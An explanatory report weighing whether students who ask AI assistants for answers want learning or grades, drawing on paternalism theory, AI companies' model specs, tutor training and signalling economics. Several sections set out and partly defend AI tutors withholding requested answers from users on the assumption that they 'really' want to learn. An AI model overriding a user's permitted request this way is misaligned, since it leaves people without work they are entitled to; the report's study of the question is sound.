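# Whether a student's deeper goal is learning or the grade

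## What is in dispute when a student asks an AI for the answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT can do most of the coursework that schools and universities set. Many students use them for delegation, which means having an AI produce the work that the student hands in. Other assistants show tutoring behaviour, which means giving hints, questions or explanations instead of the finished answer. People who build or recommend such tutors often defend them by saying that students who ask for the answer really want to learn, but this may be false of many students.

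Suppose three students each send an assistant this request: "Solve this statistics problem set, due at midnight." One is a trainee nurse who wants to understand the method before he has to use it on a ward. Another is a film student who wants to pass a compulsory statistics course and never think about it again. The third already understands the material and could finish the set in two hours, but starts a night shift at ten. The requests are identical, but full solutions would give the film student and the night-shift student what they want, and would leave the nurse with a mark for a method he still can't use.

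### The argument for withholding the answer

The case for giving all three of them hints usually runs like this:

1. Students ask for answers.
2. Getting the answer can reduce learning.
3. Students' deeper goal is to learn.
4. So an assistant that withholds the answer serves students better than one that obeys.

Nobody disputes step 1. Evidence supports step 2, since AI help can lower scores on an unaided test, which students take without AI so that researchers can measure what they have learned. The rest of this report is about step 3. A student's deeper goal is what the student wants most when a request conflicts with a longer-term aim. People also dispute whether every student has one such goal.

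The conclusion depends heavily on step 3. Suppose the film student wants only to pass. Steps 1 and 2 still hold, since she asks for the answer and getting it leaves her knowing less statistics. But she would happily accept that loss, and an assistant that withholds the answer takes up her evening, and perhaps lowers her marks, for something she values less. Someone might still think that she would be better off knowing statistics, or that she ought to do her own work. Either could be true, but these aren't claims about her goals, so they don't support the conclusion that the assistant is serving those goals.

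Step 3 is also a generalisation, so it could be true of most students but not of the one asking for the answer. It has to be true of the task at hand, too. The film student may care a great deal about learning to edit film but not about learning what this task teaches.

Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab make a version of the argument. They hold that people need to struggle to develop new skills, that students may prefer systems that spare them the struggle, and that a user's preference is therefore a poor guide to how much the user learns. This supports step 2. For step 3, they offer only their own memories of learning to program, including days of debugging that they disliked at the time and now value. Those memories are probably accurate, but they come from people who went on to work in computer science and found the struggle useful. A film student who never uses statistics again may look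 back on her problem sets differently.

The same researchers developed Tutor CoPilot, a system that suggests hints and guiding questions to human tutors, so they have a stake in this dispute, as most parties to it do. A company that sells AI tutors to schools would like it to be true that students' deeper goal is learning. A university needs employers to trust its degrees, and widespread delegation threatens that trust. A firm whose assistant hands over finished work has the opposite interest, in believing that students know best, because satisfied customers come back. These interests don't make step 3 true or false, but they are a reason to ask who is saying that learning is the deeper goal and what they stand to gain, and to look for evidence from the students themselves.

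### Paternalism about means and about ends

Philosophers call overriding a request on these grounds paternalism. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions for it: the act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented to it, and whoever interferes does so only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

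Consent is the easiest of these to apply to an AI tutor. If a student asks in September for only hints, and the tutor still gives her only hints in December, she has consented to this, even if she regrets it by then.

It is harder to say whether the assistant interferes with the student. Dworkin counts lying, and withholding information that a person has a right to have, as clear cases of interference. He is less sure about a father who doubts one child's financial sense and leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. The child had no legal claim on the money, so it is unclear what the father has interfered with. An assistant that declines to solve a problem set is a bit like the father. The student can use a different assistant or do the work, and it isn't obvious that anyone has a right to worked solutions from a chatbot. The economist Julian Le Grand (2018), writing about governments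 in *Future Imperfect*, avoids this problem by defining paternalism by its purpose. He counts an intervention as paternalistic if it is meant to address an individual's failure of judgement and to further that individual's own good. An assistant that gives hints because it thinks the student has asked for the wrong thing fits that description, even if it hasn't restricted anyone's liberty. Le Grand also points out that his definition leaves open who decides what the individual's good is. With AI tutors, that could be the student, the teacher, the school or the company that trained the model.

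Under the condition about motive, many refusals that look paternalistic don't count as paternalism. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In one example, a developer tells the model to act as a maths tutor for a ninth-grade algebra student and to give hints, one step at a time, without revealing the solution. When the developer and the student want different things, the model follows the developer's instruction. It doesn't have to judge what the student wants deep down, because it withholds the answer on the developer's orders. Whether anyone is being paternalistic therefore depends on the developer's reasons. A school that commissions such a tutor to stop cheating is protecting the integrity of its grades. If the same school says it is only giving students what they truly want, that is a different claim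 and needs evidence.

Paternalism also comes in two kinds, and the three students show why the difference matters. Means paternalism corrects how someone pursues a goal they hold, while ends paternalism replaces the goal. Dworkin calls these "weak" and "strong" paternalism and illustrates them with road safety. If a driver prefers safety to convenience, forcing them to wear a seatbelt only helps them get what they want. But if a motorcyclist prefers the wind in their hair to greater safety, forcing them to wear a helmet means deciding that they have the wrong values.

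Withholding the answer from the trainee nurse is means paternalism, because he wants to learn the method, and hints serve that aim while copying the solutions would defeat it. Withholding it from the film student is ends paternalism, because she is not mistaken about how to pass the course, and the assistant has replaced her goal of passing with the goal of learning. The night-shift student is harder to classify. This student may value learning as much as the nurse does but has already learned the material, so there is no mistake for the hints to correct. The assistant would intend to act as a means paternalist but would be wrong about the facts.

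According to Le Grand, evidence that people make mistakes can justify means paternalism but not ends paternalism, because ends are a matter of values and no experiment can refute them. Some theorists disagree and argue that evidence can also show people choosing ends they would drop if they had more experience. Still, ends paternalism is clearly harder to defend, so anyone who already favours withholding the answer from the film student has a motive to describe her as someone who wants to learn. If she wants only to pass, they have to argue that her priorities are wrong, whereas if she wants, deep down, to learn, refusing her is a friendly correction that research on how people learn can support.

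The seatbelt example also makes the line between means and ends look clearer than it is. The economist B. Douglas Bernheim separates direct judgements, about outcomes that people care about for their own sake, from indirect judgements, about the options that lead to them. His example is Norma, who prefers apples but mistakenly picks the red box and gets a pear. Her indirect judgement about the box was wrong, but Bernheim holds that her direct judgement about the fruit deserves deference. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, objects that apples are hardly an ultimate objective either, and that nearly all the choices regulators deal with involve indirect judgements.

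A pass in statistics is like the apple. The film student wants it for the sake of the degree, and the degree for the sake of a career. The nurse's wish to learn isn't an ultimate goal either, since he wants the method for the sake of his patients. Both chains eventually lead to something like a life that goes well. If we treat that as the goal, even the bossiest interference could pass for help with the means, whereas if the goal is only to "hand this in by midnight", every interference replaces it. Calling a goal "deeper" doesn't settle how far down the chain to go. Defining the term by a conflict helps somewhat, because we can then ask a question that has an answer: if this student could keep only the learning or only the mark, which would they choose?

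Another approach is to ask what the student would approve of after informed and unhurried thought, which is called reflective endorsement. Defenders of paternalist policies often appeal to something similar, people's "true" preferences, meaning those that people would endorse with full information and enough willpower. Le Grand reports the main objection, that this arbitrarily privileges one set of a person's preferences over another. The economist Robert Sugden goes further and argues that such preferences belong to an "inner rational agent" that has no basis in psychology. If Sugden is right, the question of what the film student would want after ideal reflection may have no definite answer.

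OpenAI has tried to combine parts of both views. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision on the ground that models need to understand people's intentions and values, beyond the specific instructions they receive. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage most relevant to the student's request. According to the passage, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. It may raise these with the user, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. By that standard, an assistant could remind the film student that her final exam will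 test the same method, but it could not act as if she had already chosen to learn it.

### Wanting, benefit and obligation

People arguing about AI tutors often fail to distinguish between what the student wants, what would be good for the student, and what the student owes the school.

Step 3 is only about what the student wants, which is a matter of psychological fact. Researchers distinguish a learning orientation (valuing study for what it teaches) from a grade orientation (valuing study for the marks it earns). They measure the two separately, so a student can hold both strongly, or neither.

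What is good for the student is a separate question from what the student wants, because people can want things that are bad for them. Sunstein asks whether people's choices promote their welfare and answers "sometimes". In favour of deference, he cites John Stuart Mill, who argued that individuals know their own circumstances far better than outsiders do, and that outsiders rely on general presumptions that may be wrong or may not fit the case. An assistant with only eight words to go on knows very little about the student's circumstances. But Sunstein also notes that choosing well requires predicting how one will feel later, and that outsiders with expertise can sometimes predict this better. A lecturer who has taught nurses for twenty years may well know which parts of the course they later regret not learning. Sunstein concludes with a presumption in favour of respecting choices that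 mainly affect the chooser, provided the chooser is informed and reasonably free of bias, but he allows welfare considerations to override it.

What benefits a student depends partly on why degrees raise earnings. Human capital theory holds that study makes people more capable, while signalling theory holds that a degree reveals traits they already had. If human capital explains more of the effect, the film student's lack of statistics could hurt her later, at least if her work requires it. If signalling explains more, her credential (a grade, certificate or degree that others use to judge her) may serve her about as well without the statistics. Establishing which theory explains more would not show what she wants tonight.

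The dispute is also about what the student owes the school. Students may owe it their own work because they accepted its rules when they enrolled, or because their classmates did the problem set honestly. Handing in the assistant's solutions breaks a rule only if the course forbids delegation, but then all three students break it, including the night-shift student, who would lose no learning by it. An assistant that refuses in order to uphold such a rule is not acting paternalistically, because its reason has nothing to do with the student's own good. Protecting the nurse's future patients is another such reason. But the school's own requirements can be paternalistic. Dworkin's opening examples include a philosophy department that requires its students to take logic. The film student's compulsory course may be a similar case, and an assistant that gives her hints would then be enforcing the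 school's opinion of what is good for her.

### The four views

One view is that students want to learn, and ask for the answer because of a deadline, a lapse or a misunderstanding of how learning works. Others hold that students want the grade, the time or the credential, and that this is a rational response to what schools and employers reward. A third view is that students have several goals at once, some not yet formed, so there may be no single deeper goal for an assistant to serve. A fourth is that an assistant should not judge a student's goals at all. OpenAI gives this view some support in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, where it says it wants models to follow applicable instructions even when some people would disagree with the result, because the company values human autonomy.

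## The view that students want to learn, even when they ask for the answer

People who hold this view accept that students who ask for the answer mean it, but deny that the request is good evidence of what they want most. A request typed two hours before a deadline shows what would relieve the pressure. They think an assistant can learn more about this from what the student would say when calm, the fact that the student enrolled, and the reasons people want grades.

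### The argument from reflection

Suppose someone asks the trainee nurse on a Sunday afternoon, with nothing due, whether he would like an AI to help him learn to do the problems this term or to finish his problem sets for him. He would probably choose to learn, and defenders of this view expect most students to choose the same. They trust this choice more than a request for the answer because he makes it when he is rested and thinking about the whole course.

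Having the whole course in view matters more than being rested. If the course has ten problem sets, skipping one would barely affect the nurse's work on the ward, so on any given Thursday it makes sense to save the two hours. The losses grow as he skips more, because later sets build on earlier ones, but no single night feels decisive. By the end of term he has saved twenty hours and can't use the method, a trade he would have turned down if offered it in September. This can happen even if he isn't weak-willed, because he decides one night at a time. This version of the argument compares two choices he might actually make and gives a reason to prefer one, so it doesn't rely on a hidden "true self".

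But a calm student can still decide to skip a task. On Sunday the film student might see that she has a rough cut to finish by Friday and plan to have an AI do her statistics so she can spend the time editing. She has reflected as carefully as the nurse has. The night-shift student, who already knows the material, would approve of delegating the work on any day. So even if nearly every student would endorse learning from their courses in general, an assistant couldn't tell from this whether tonight's problem set is an exception.

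Sunday afternoons also distort people's judgement, because it is easy to approve of hard work that is four days off, and a student who is asked about it knows which answer sounds respectable. Surveys can show how many students give the answer that defenders of this view expect. If defenders appeal instead to what students would want after perfect reflection, they also face Sugden's doubt about whether such preferences exist.

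Defenders can reply that an assistant doesn't have to guess who the exceptions are. It could start with hints and give full solutions to anyone who says they have thought about it and just want the work done. That seems sensible, but it concedes that "she wants to learn" is only a first guess, which the film student can correct to get her solutions one message later. To justify refusing her after she has explained herself, defenders would need to know much more about her than what most students, on reflection, like.

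### The argument from role

Defenders of this view argue that a student who joins a course adopts the aim of learning what it teaches, and that asking for the answer late at night doesn't cancel that aim. They think a tutor should interpret such requests in light of it for as long as the student stays on the course. Similarly, a coach wouldn't conclude that a runner who asks to stop halfway up a hill has lost interest in getting faster.

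The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec includes a similar conflict, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts both ordering the cake straight away and flatly refusing as violations, because the first ignores the earlier request and the second makes too much of it. The approved response is to ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait a little before deciding.

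Under this approach, an earlier aim still counts, but the user can set it aside. The cake is an easier case than the problem set because the user had explicitly told the model what to guard against. A student who enrolled two years ago expressed an aim to a university, not to the model, and said nothing about statistics homework. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the spec have answers too obvious to teach a model how to handle difficult cases, and the complaint seems fair here.

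The bigger problem is that people enrol for many reasons. Some want the degree, some need a visa, and some are doing what their parents expect. The film student enrolled to make films and is taking statistics because the university requires it.

The student accepted the whole programme when she signed up for it, as a defender of this view might point out, but accepting a condition is different from wanting it. Someone who rents a flat with a no-pets rule may still want a dog. The student may well owe the university her own work, but that is a separate question from what she wants.

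Defenders of this view have a stronger case when people choose a course freely and get no credential for it. Someone who pays for an evening Spanish class that awards no certificate is probably there to learn Spanish. If that person asks an AI to write the homework, a tutor can reasonably suspect that something has gone wrong. The nurse's situation is fairly similar, because he chose a profession that uses the method, but the film student's is very different. So the argument from role is weakest for compulsory courses outside a student's main interest, which are presumably where students are most tempted to delegate their work.

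### The argument from instrumentality

According to the argument from instrumentality, a student wants a good mark in statistics because it certifies competence in statistics, so a mark without the competence doesn't give the student what they wanted it for. The argument compares grades to driving licences. Most people who want a licence also want to be able to drive, and if a corrupt examiner sold them one without a test, they still wouldn't be able to.

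This describes the nurse well. But some people get a driving licence mainly for photo identification, and they would lose little if they never learned to park. Universities issue grades that are meant to certify competence, but students can want them for other reasons. The film student wants a pass because she can't graduate without one, and if nobody ever asks her to analyse data, she gets everything she wants from it.

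Defenders reply that a student who delegates will be found out, either in the next course, which builds on this one, or by an employer. That depends on the student's plans, and it may be false for the film student. Defenders also reply that if everyone delegated, employers would stop trusting the grade and it would be worth less to everybody, including her. That gives her a reason to want other students to do their own work, but much less reason to do hers, because one more delegated problem set won't change what employers think of the degree.

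If most of the marks for the course come from an exam that students sit without AI, even someone who cares only about passing has to learn the method. Hints would then serve the film student well, and a tutor could explain this to her without claiming to know her deeper goal.

### What AI developers say that users want

AI companies have a commercial interest in saying that students want to learn, but they mostly stop short of saying so in the rules they publish for their general-purpose models.

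An older version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) came closest to attributing a wish to learn to everyone. When instructions were ambiguous, a model was to assume, unless it had reason to think otherwise, that every user had "a weak preference towards self-actualization" and some care for kindness, truth and human flourishing. Self-actualization means roughly the development of one's own abilities, so it would presumably include a wish to learn. But OpenAI made this a default assumption without claiming that it was true of any particular user, and said that it must never override instructions. It therefore makes no difference for the film student, who wrote "solve this", though it might have tipped a model towards explaining if she had written "help me with this problem set".

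In the October 2026 version, OpenAI mostly leaves the goal to the user. It calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes its explanation of the phrase, "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", which doesn't specify what matters to them. Another of the five values is human agency, which OpenAI takes to mean strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The film student's request puts two parts of that value in conflict, because hints would do more for her understanding but solutions would respect her choice.

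A new rule in the same version addresses this conflict. According to 日本時事新聞, when a request conflicts with learning a skill that the user says they want to acquire, the model should briefly explain the trade-off, without an unwanted lecture, and let the user choose between handing over the task and working on it together. If the nurse has said he wants to master the method, the model should point out the trade-off and let him decide. The rule doesn't apply to the film student because she has said nothing of the kind. OpenAI also tells the model to distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred, and "she is a student, so she wants to learn" is an inference.

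In the passage on paternalism that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI does allow that a user might, on reflection, recognise "that a choice that seems harder in the moment better serves their deeper commitments". This is the argument from reflection, but OpenAI says only that a user *might* come to think so. Some press coverage made the revision sound bolder. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, wrote that the model should grasp what people actually want rather than follow instructions word for word. A reader could take that as permission to override the film student, which OpenAI doesn't give. She also notes that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the spec, so all of this describes the company's aims.

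Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The case changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. So Anthropic doesn't presume that users want to learn, but it leaves the model more room for inference than OpenAI's rule about skills does.

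The companies avoid the question in a different way, by letting students choose a learning mode. OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT in 2025 that works through problems step by step with the student, and Google and Anthropic released similar modes. A student who chooses such a mode has told the company what they want, at least for that session. Offering both finished answers and guided learning also suits the companies commercially, because they can serve both the nurse and the film student. A company that took a firm view about what students really want would lose one of them.

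OpenAI lets other businesses decide on a student's behalf to give hints instead of answers. In its maths-tutor example, the student tells the model to ignore the developer's hints-only rule and solve the problem. The approved reply asks the student how they might turn the problem into an equation. OpenAI gives developers this latitude partly because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will be less competitive in an open market. That check is weak in education, where the school often pays for the tutor. Students who dislike the tutor can open another assistant, but the school may keep paying for it.

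### How teachers' judgements enter a tutor's training

A developer can also build an assumption about students' goals into a model without writing it down, through the people it asks to judge the model's replies. Google's LearnLM, a version of its Gemini models trained for teaching, is a useful example. In *LearnLM: Improving Gemini for Learning* (2024), Google's researchers explain that they didn't want to commit the model to one definition of good teaching. They trained it to follow instructions about how to teach, and left teachers and developers to write those instructions. The evaluation worked roughly like this:

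1. The researchers prepared scenarios, each with a subject, a description of a student and a learning goal.
2. Experts in teaching played the student and held conversations with LearnLM and with rival models.
3. Other experts read the conversations and rated the models on qualities of good tutoring, such as whether they encouraged active learning and stimulated curiosity.
4. The researchers compared the ratings. On average, the experts preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, to Claude 3.5 and to the Gemini model it was built from.

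Someone writes the student's goal into the scenario at step 1, so at step 3 the raters judge how well each model served a goal that no student chose. The experts who played students could imitate boredom or impatience, but they weren't under the time pressure a real student might face, such as a work shift starting at ten.

Judgements of this kind can be used to train a model as well as measure it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare pairs of replies and say which is better. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and the developer then trains the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Suppose teachers compare a full solution to the film student's problem set with a hint about the first question. Teachers who are looking for active learning will prefer the hint. They have no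 reason to credit the full solution for saving her an evening, because they are rating the quality of the teaching. After thousands of such comparisons, the assistant will tend to give hints to students who write what she wrote, even if nobody involved believes that she wants to learn.

Defenders can fairly say that a tutor should be judged on its teaching, and that teachers are well placed to judge it. Google's results are good evidence that experts think LearnLM teaches better than the models it was compared with, but they aren't evidence that it gives students what they want. A company that cited them to show this would be reporting the teachers' view of the students' goals. To find out whether students agree, a developer could wait a few weeks, then ask students who had requested an answer and received a hint whether they were glad of the hint.

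## The view that students want the grade, and that this is rational

People who hold this view take the film student at her word. They think she asked for solutions because she wants to pass, and that wanting to pass is sensible given how universities and employers treat students. Some of the evidence predates AI assistants by decades.

### How grades came first at Kansas

The sociologists Howard Becker, Blanche Geer and Everett Hughes spent three years observing undergraduates at the University of Kansas. In *Making the Grade* (1968; reissued as Becker 1995), they concluded that most students shared a "grade-point average perspective". (A grade-point average, or GPA, is the mean of a student's marks across courses, usually out of four.) Students with this perspective treat good grades as what college requires of them and direct their effort accordingly.

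In *Making the Grade Revisited*, his essay for the reissue, Becker explains that he and his co-authors reached this idea by comparing different parts of student life. In student government and on the student newspaper, students had some power to bargain with the university. They ran their friendships and love lives more or less as they pleased. But in academic matters the staff chose the courses, set the work, marked it and decided what followed from the marks, and students had no say in any of it. Becker thinks that people in such a position, if they can talk to one another, develop shared ways of coping with it. At Kansas these centred on grades.

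This explanation concerns the students' situation more than their characters. Becker contrasts university students with music students, who choose their teachers and help set the aims of their lessons, and with people at commercial language schools, whose only test is whether they can manage in a country where the language is spoken. The same person could work for grades at university and study Spanish in the evening without thinking about grades.

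At university, working for marks can conflict with learning. Beaty, Gibbs and Morgan, in *Learning Orientations and Study Contracts*, quote a Kansas student who complained that in many courses people got the grade and came out knowing nothing, and that trying to really learn something would put you at a disadvantage. Becker blames teachers, whose tests and assignments tend to punish students for following their own interests. A student who spends a week on one fascinating question in a history course has less time for the nine others that might be on the exam.

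Grades can matter a great deal even to a student who cares about the subject. Placier (1995), in *But I Have to Have an A*, describes teaching on a teacher-training programme in Missouri that required students to keep a GPA of 2.75. Those who fell below it, even by 0.001, could not continue. Some students came to her office saying that they had to have an A and asking what they could do to get it. A student who badly wants to learn to teach would be unwise to put learning the material in any one course ahead of the mark, because a low mark could end their training.

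*Making the Grade* describes one American university around 1960, and doesn't claim that students had no other motives or that every student thought this way all the time. But the pattern seems to have lasted. Placier cites a 1988 study that still found it. Becker argues that rising average grades only made students worry about getting higher ones. He tells of a new professor who gave everyone in a seminar a 3.5, which left two students distraught because their own department regarded 3.5 as close to failing. *The GPA Perspective* (Rabow, Choi and Purdy, 1998) disagrees with *Making the Grade* about where the perspective comes from. It found that the students it studied had learned it from parents and schoolteachers before they reached college. If so, many students might still put grades first at a university that gave them more say over their courses.

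### Learning or the diploma

Grades matter to students partly because they matter to people outside the university. The historian of education David Labaree argued in *How to Succeed in School Without Really Learning* (1997) that Americans have come to treat schooling largely as a contest for credentials, which families use to get ahead of other families. He distinguishes an education's use value, what the student can do with the knowledge, from its exchange value, what the credential can be traded for. A student who wants only the exchange value has good reason to get the credential with as little work as possible.

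In a contest, other people's results matter too. When Placier offered a retake to the 16 students out of 120 who had got a D or an F in an exam, their classmates were furious, including one who had a B. They complained that it was unfair to help people who hadn't worked. That may fully explain their anger, but it also makes sense if a classmate's second chance makes one's own B worth a little less.

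The economist Bryan Caplan (2017) goes further than Labaree. In *The Case Against Education*, he argues for a strong form of the signalling theory, in which the main function of education is to certify intelligence, work ethic and conformity. He asks people to choose between an elite education without the diploma and the diploma without the education. Salvo's *Putting Liberty Back in Liberal Education* asks its readers the same question about Princeton. This is like asking whether the film student would rather keep the learning or the mark, but for a whole degree.

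If a degree paid only because of what people learned, the education would be the obvious choice over the diploma. As a reader's comment on the blog Econlib (2016) recalls the moral, anyone who has to think about the choice has admitted that education is mostly signalling. "Mostly" seems too strong. Someone who is torn presumably values the two about equally, so their hesitation shows that the diploma is worth a lot by itself, but not that the education is worth little.

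The question is also a poor measure of how much people want to learn. The Salvo article repeats the observation that anyone can walk into Princeton lectures without being stopped. Since the education is available free and the diploma isn't, even someone who loved learning might choose the diploma and then sit in on the lectures. Caplan's supporters could fairly reply that very few people sit in on them.

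Caplan applies his argument to cheating in a *Wall Street Journal* article, which he quotes in *The Case Against Education Makes the WSJ*. He says that college is one of the few products whose buyers try to get as little as possible, and that cheating is a rational choice when students can get credentials without learning. He has a stake in this, since he wants drastic cuts in government spending on education, which are easier to defend if students aren't there to learn. Still, his description fits the film student's attitude to statistics quite well.

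### What cheap coursework does to a credential

If every student takes the shortcut, the credential may stop being worth having. The standard explanation is the economist Michael Spence's model in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which an employer can't tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them. The employer can see their education, which is informative if getting it is less of a burden, in fees, time and unpleasantness, for more able people.

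In his simplest example, less able workers produce 1 and more able workers produce 2. Education up to level y costs a less able worker y and a more able worker y/2, and it adds nothing to what either produces. Employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a required level and 1 to everyone else.

A less able worker who meets the requirement ends up with 2 minus the required level, which is more than the 1 they would get without it only if the level is below 1. A more able worker ends up with 2 minus half the required level, which is more than 1 as long as the level is below 2. So any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the groups. At 1.5, a less able worker would end up with 0.5 by enrolling, so they stay out, while a more able worker ends up with 1.25 and enrols. Employers then find that graduates do produce 2, so they keep paying them 2, even though nobody has learned anything useful.

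Suppose AI cuts the cost of coursework to y/4 for everyone. Reaching level 1.5 then costs only 0.375, so a less able worker can enrol and net 1.625. Everyone enrols. If the two groups are the same size, employers discover that graduates now produce 1.5 on average and cut graduates' pay to 1.5.

| Situation, with a required level of 1.5 | Less able worker ends up with | More able worker ends up with |
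|---|---|---|
| Coursework costs y and y/2 | 1 (doesn't enrol) | 1.25 |
| Coursework costs everyone y/4, employers still pay graduates 2 | 1.625 | 1.625 |
| Employers cut graduate pay to 1.5 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

By the last row, students' shortcuts, though sensible for each of them, have left employers unable to tell from the degree who is more able. But people still have to get one, because employers still assume that anyone without it produces only 1. Spence describes outcomes like this, in which a job requirement survives although it conveys no information. Compared with the first row, the more able are worse off and the less able are slightly better off. Both groups would do better than in the last row if nobody enrolled and employers paid everyone 1.5.

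Raising the required level wouldn't repair the signal, because when both groups face the same cost, any level that deters one group also deters the other. If AI had instead halved each group's costs, to y/2 and y/4, a required level between 2 and 4 would still separate them, so the damage comes from the costs being equal rather than low. Real AI tools probably fall somewhere between these cases, since better-prepared students may get better work out of them. AI doesn't make unaided tests easier, so a university that wants its degrees to keep their meaning has a reason to give those tests more weight.

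Spence says that no one in his example is acting irrationally as an individual, even in a case where everyone would prefer no signalling at all. Likewise, the film student could, without contradicting herself, support a university rule against delegation because she wants employers to respect her degree, and still break the rule on a night when she expects to get away with it.

### When it pays to delegate

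Spence's model explains what happens to the credential, but it treats coursework only as a burden and leaves out any wish to learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) models the student's own choice in order to interpret an experiment in which undergraduates wrote essays with or without AI.

In the model, a student divides effort between research (reading and searching) and writing. Both produce knowledge, which improves the essay, and writing also improves it directly. The student assigns a value to each unit of knowledge and each unit of essay quality, and weighs these against the burden of the effort, which rises faster the harder they work. Without AI, even a student who cares only about the mark learns something, because research and writing are the only way to produce a good essay. This meant that what students wanted mattered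 less to teachers.

AI changes the choice in two ways. As a tutor, it can explain things to the student, so each unit of research produces more knowledge. It can also write the essay. If the student hands in the AI's essay, their own work no longer affects the mark, so they put less effort into both research and writing, and learn less. A student who is curious about the topic might still read about it and take notes, but only for the sake of the knowledge.

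The student delegates if:

*value of the AI's essay + value of the time saved ≥ value of the knowledge given up + value of the student's own essay, after subtracting the extra effort it takes*

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose delegating would gain a student 15 marks and save her 10 units of effort, but leave her with 10 fewer units of knowledge. If she values each mark at 0.2 and each unit of effort saved at 1, the benefit is 3 + 10 = 13. So she delegates unless she values a unit of knowledge at more than 1.3.

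Most of that benefit is saved effort, so she may delegate even if the AI writes worse than she does. If delegating lost her 15 marks instead of gaining them, the benefit would fall to 10 − 3 = 7, and she would still delegate unless a unit of knowledge were worth more than 0.7. Contractor and Reyes find the same thing in the full model, where a student may knowingly hand in a worse essay to save time and effort. Such a student isn't trying to get the best possible grade, and often wants a good enough grade and a free evening, so "students want the grade" oversimplifies this view.

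An exam can lead a student to write an essay she would otherwise delegate. Suppose she values a unit of knowledge at 1 and therefore delegates. Her lecturer then announces an unaided test in which each unit of knowledge will earn her 2 marks, together worth 0.4 to her. Knowledge is now worth 1.4 per unit to her, so she writes the essay herself, though she is no more curious about the topic. In the model, the value of knowledge includes outside rewards for having it, such as grades and later pay, as well as interest in the subject.

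Contractor and Reyes say that students who see college mainly as a signal have more reason to delegate coursework, because the benefits they expect from a degree depend less on learning. They add that grade inflation may also encourage delegation. If high marks are easy to get, ambitious students may try to distinguish themselves outside their courses and delegate coursework to make time for it.

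Their remark and Spence's model together imply that students who think a degree is only a signal will delegate the most. If enough of them do, coursework will no longer be harder for less able students than for more able ones, and the degree will stop being the signal they wanted.

Long before they had AI, students were weighing how hard to work against how much a degree would help them. Beaty and colleagues describe a student interviewed at the University of Surrey who was taking a hotel and catering degree. The student expected a third, the lowest class of honours, and thought they could do better, but wasn't that bothered because industry didn't seem to give the degree much recognition.

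Contractor and Reyes's model assumes that students know roughly how much learning they give up. If the film student thinks she is giving up 2 units of knowledge when she is really giving up 10, she might delegate even though her own values favour doing the work. The model shows what would be rational for a student with given values and accurate beliefs, but not whether real students' beliefs are accurate.

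### Whether the shortcut is short-sighted

Critics often say that such students trade something lasting for a free evening. People who consider the choice rational reply that it depends on how the student uses the evening. The night-shift student, who needs the time for paid work, is not neglecting the future, and neither is a student who spends it with an ill parent.

Some students save time on one subject to spend it on another. Beaty and colleagues describe a Surrey student who copied as many essays as possible in psychology and philosophy and did the minimum of work in both, but read as much sociology as time allowed. The student put so much extra material into the sociology essays that they hardly ever answered the question set. This student cared enough about learning to risk losing marks in sociology, though a philosophy tutor might have concluded that he or she had no interest in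 learning. Without the shortcuts in philosophy, the student could easily have learned less sociology.

The film student, too, arguably makes the more far-sighted choice when she spends an evening on her rough cut instead of the problem set, because she is thinking about her career rather than the one course her lecturer has in mind.

The students in the study by Rabow and colleagues gave up health, relationships and hobbies to keep their marks high. An AI that does some of the coursework would let such students keep the marks and regain some of what they gave up. It is hard to call that a bad choice without assuming that coursework matters more than friends.

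Some students will spend the time they save looking at their phones. The view requires only that the time is theirs to use, not that they use it well. This reply is weaker for students who never weighed the trade, such as the nurse if he skips his problem sets one night at a time. Even if he spent those evenings well, that doesn't show that he made a good plan.

### Why a rational shortcut doesn't show that learning is unwanted

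A student who rationally delegates may still want to learn. In the example above, the student delegates unless a unit of knowledge is worth more than 1.3 to her. Suppose it is worth 1.2. She then gives up knowledge worth 12 to her for a benefit of 13, so she wanted very much to learn and only narrowly decided against it. Another student, who values knowledge at zero, would also delegate and would send the assistant the same request.

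A student's choice can also change while his wish to learn stays the same. Suppose the nurse values a unit of knowledge at 1.5 and the other numbers are unchanged. On a free evening he does the work. The next evening he has an early shift ahead, which makes the time worth 4 more to him. The benefit of delegating is now 17, so he would do the work himself only if he valued a unit of knowledge at more than 1.7. He still values it at 1.5, so he asks the AI for the answer.

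*Making the Grade* supports this objection more than one might expect. The Kansas student who said that people were getting grades without learning anything was complaining, and thought those people were working for the wrong reason. According to Placier, the book argued that staff who wanted students to care about learning would have to change how they graded, and perhaps abolish grades. That advice would make little sense if students had no interest in learning. Rabow and colleagues also report that writing about the perspective seemed to help students take a more active attitude towards it, which hints that some had absorbed it without choosing it. This is weak evidence, since students writing for researchers may want to sound thoughtful.

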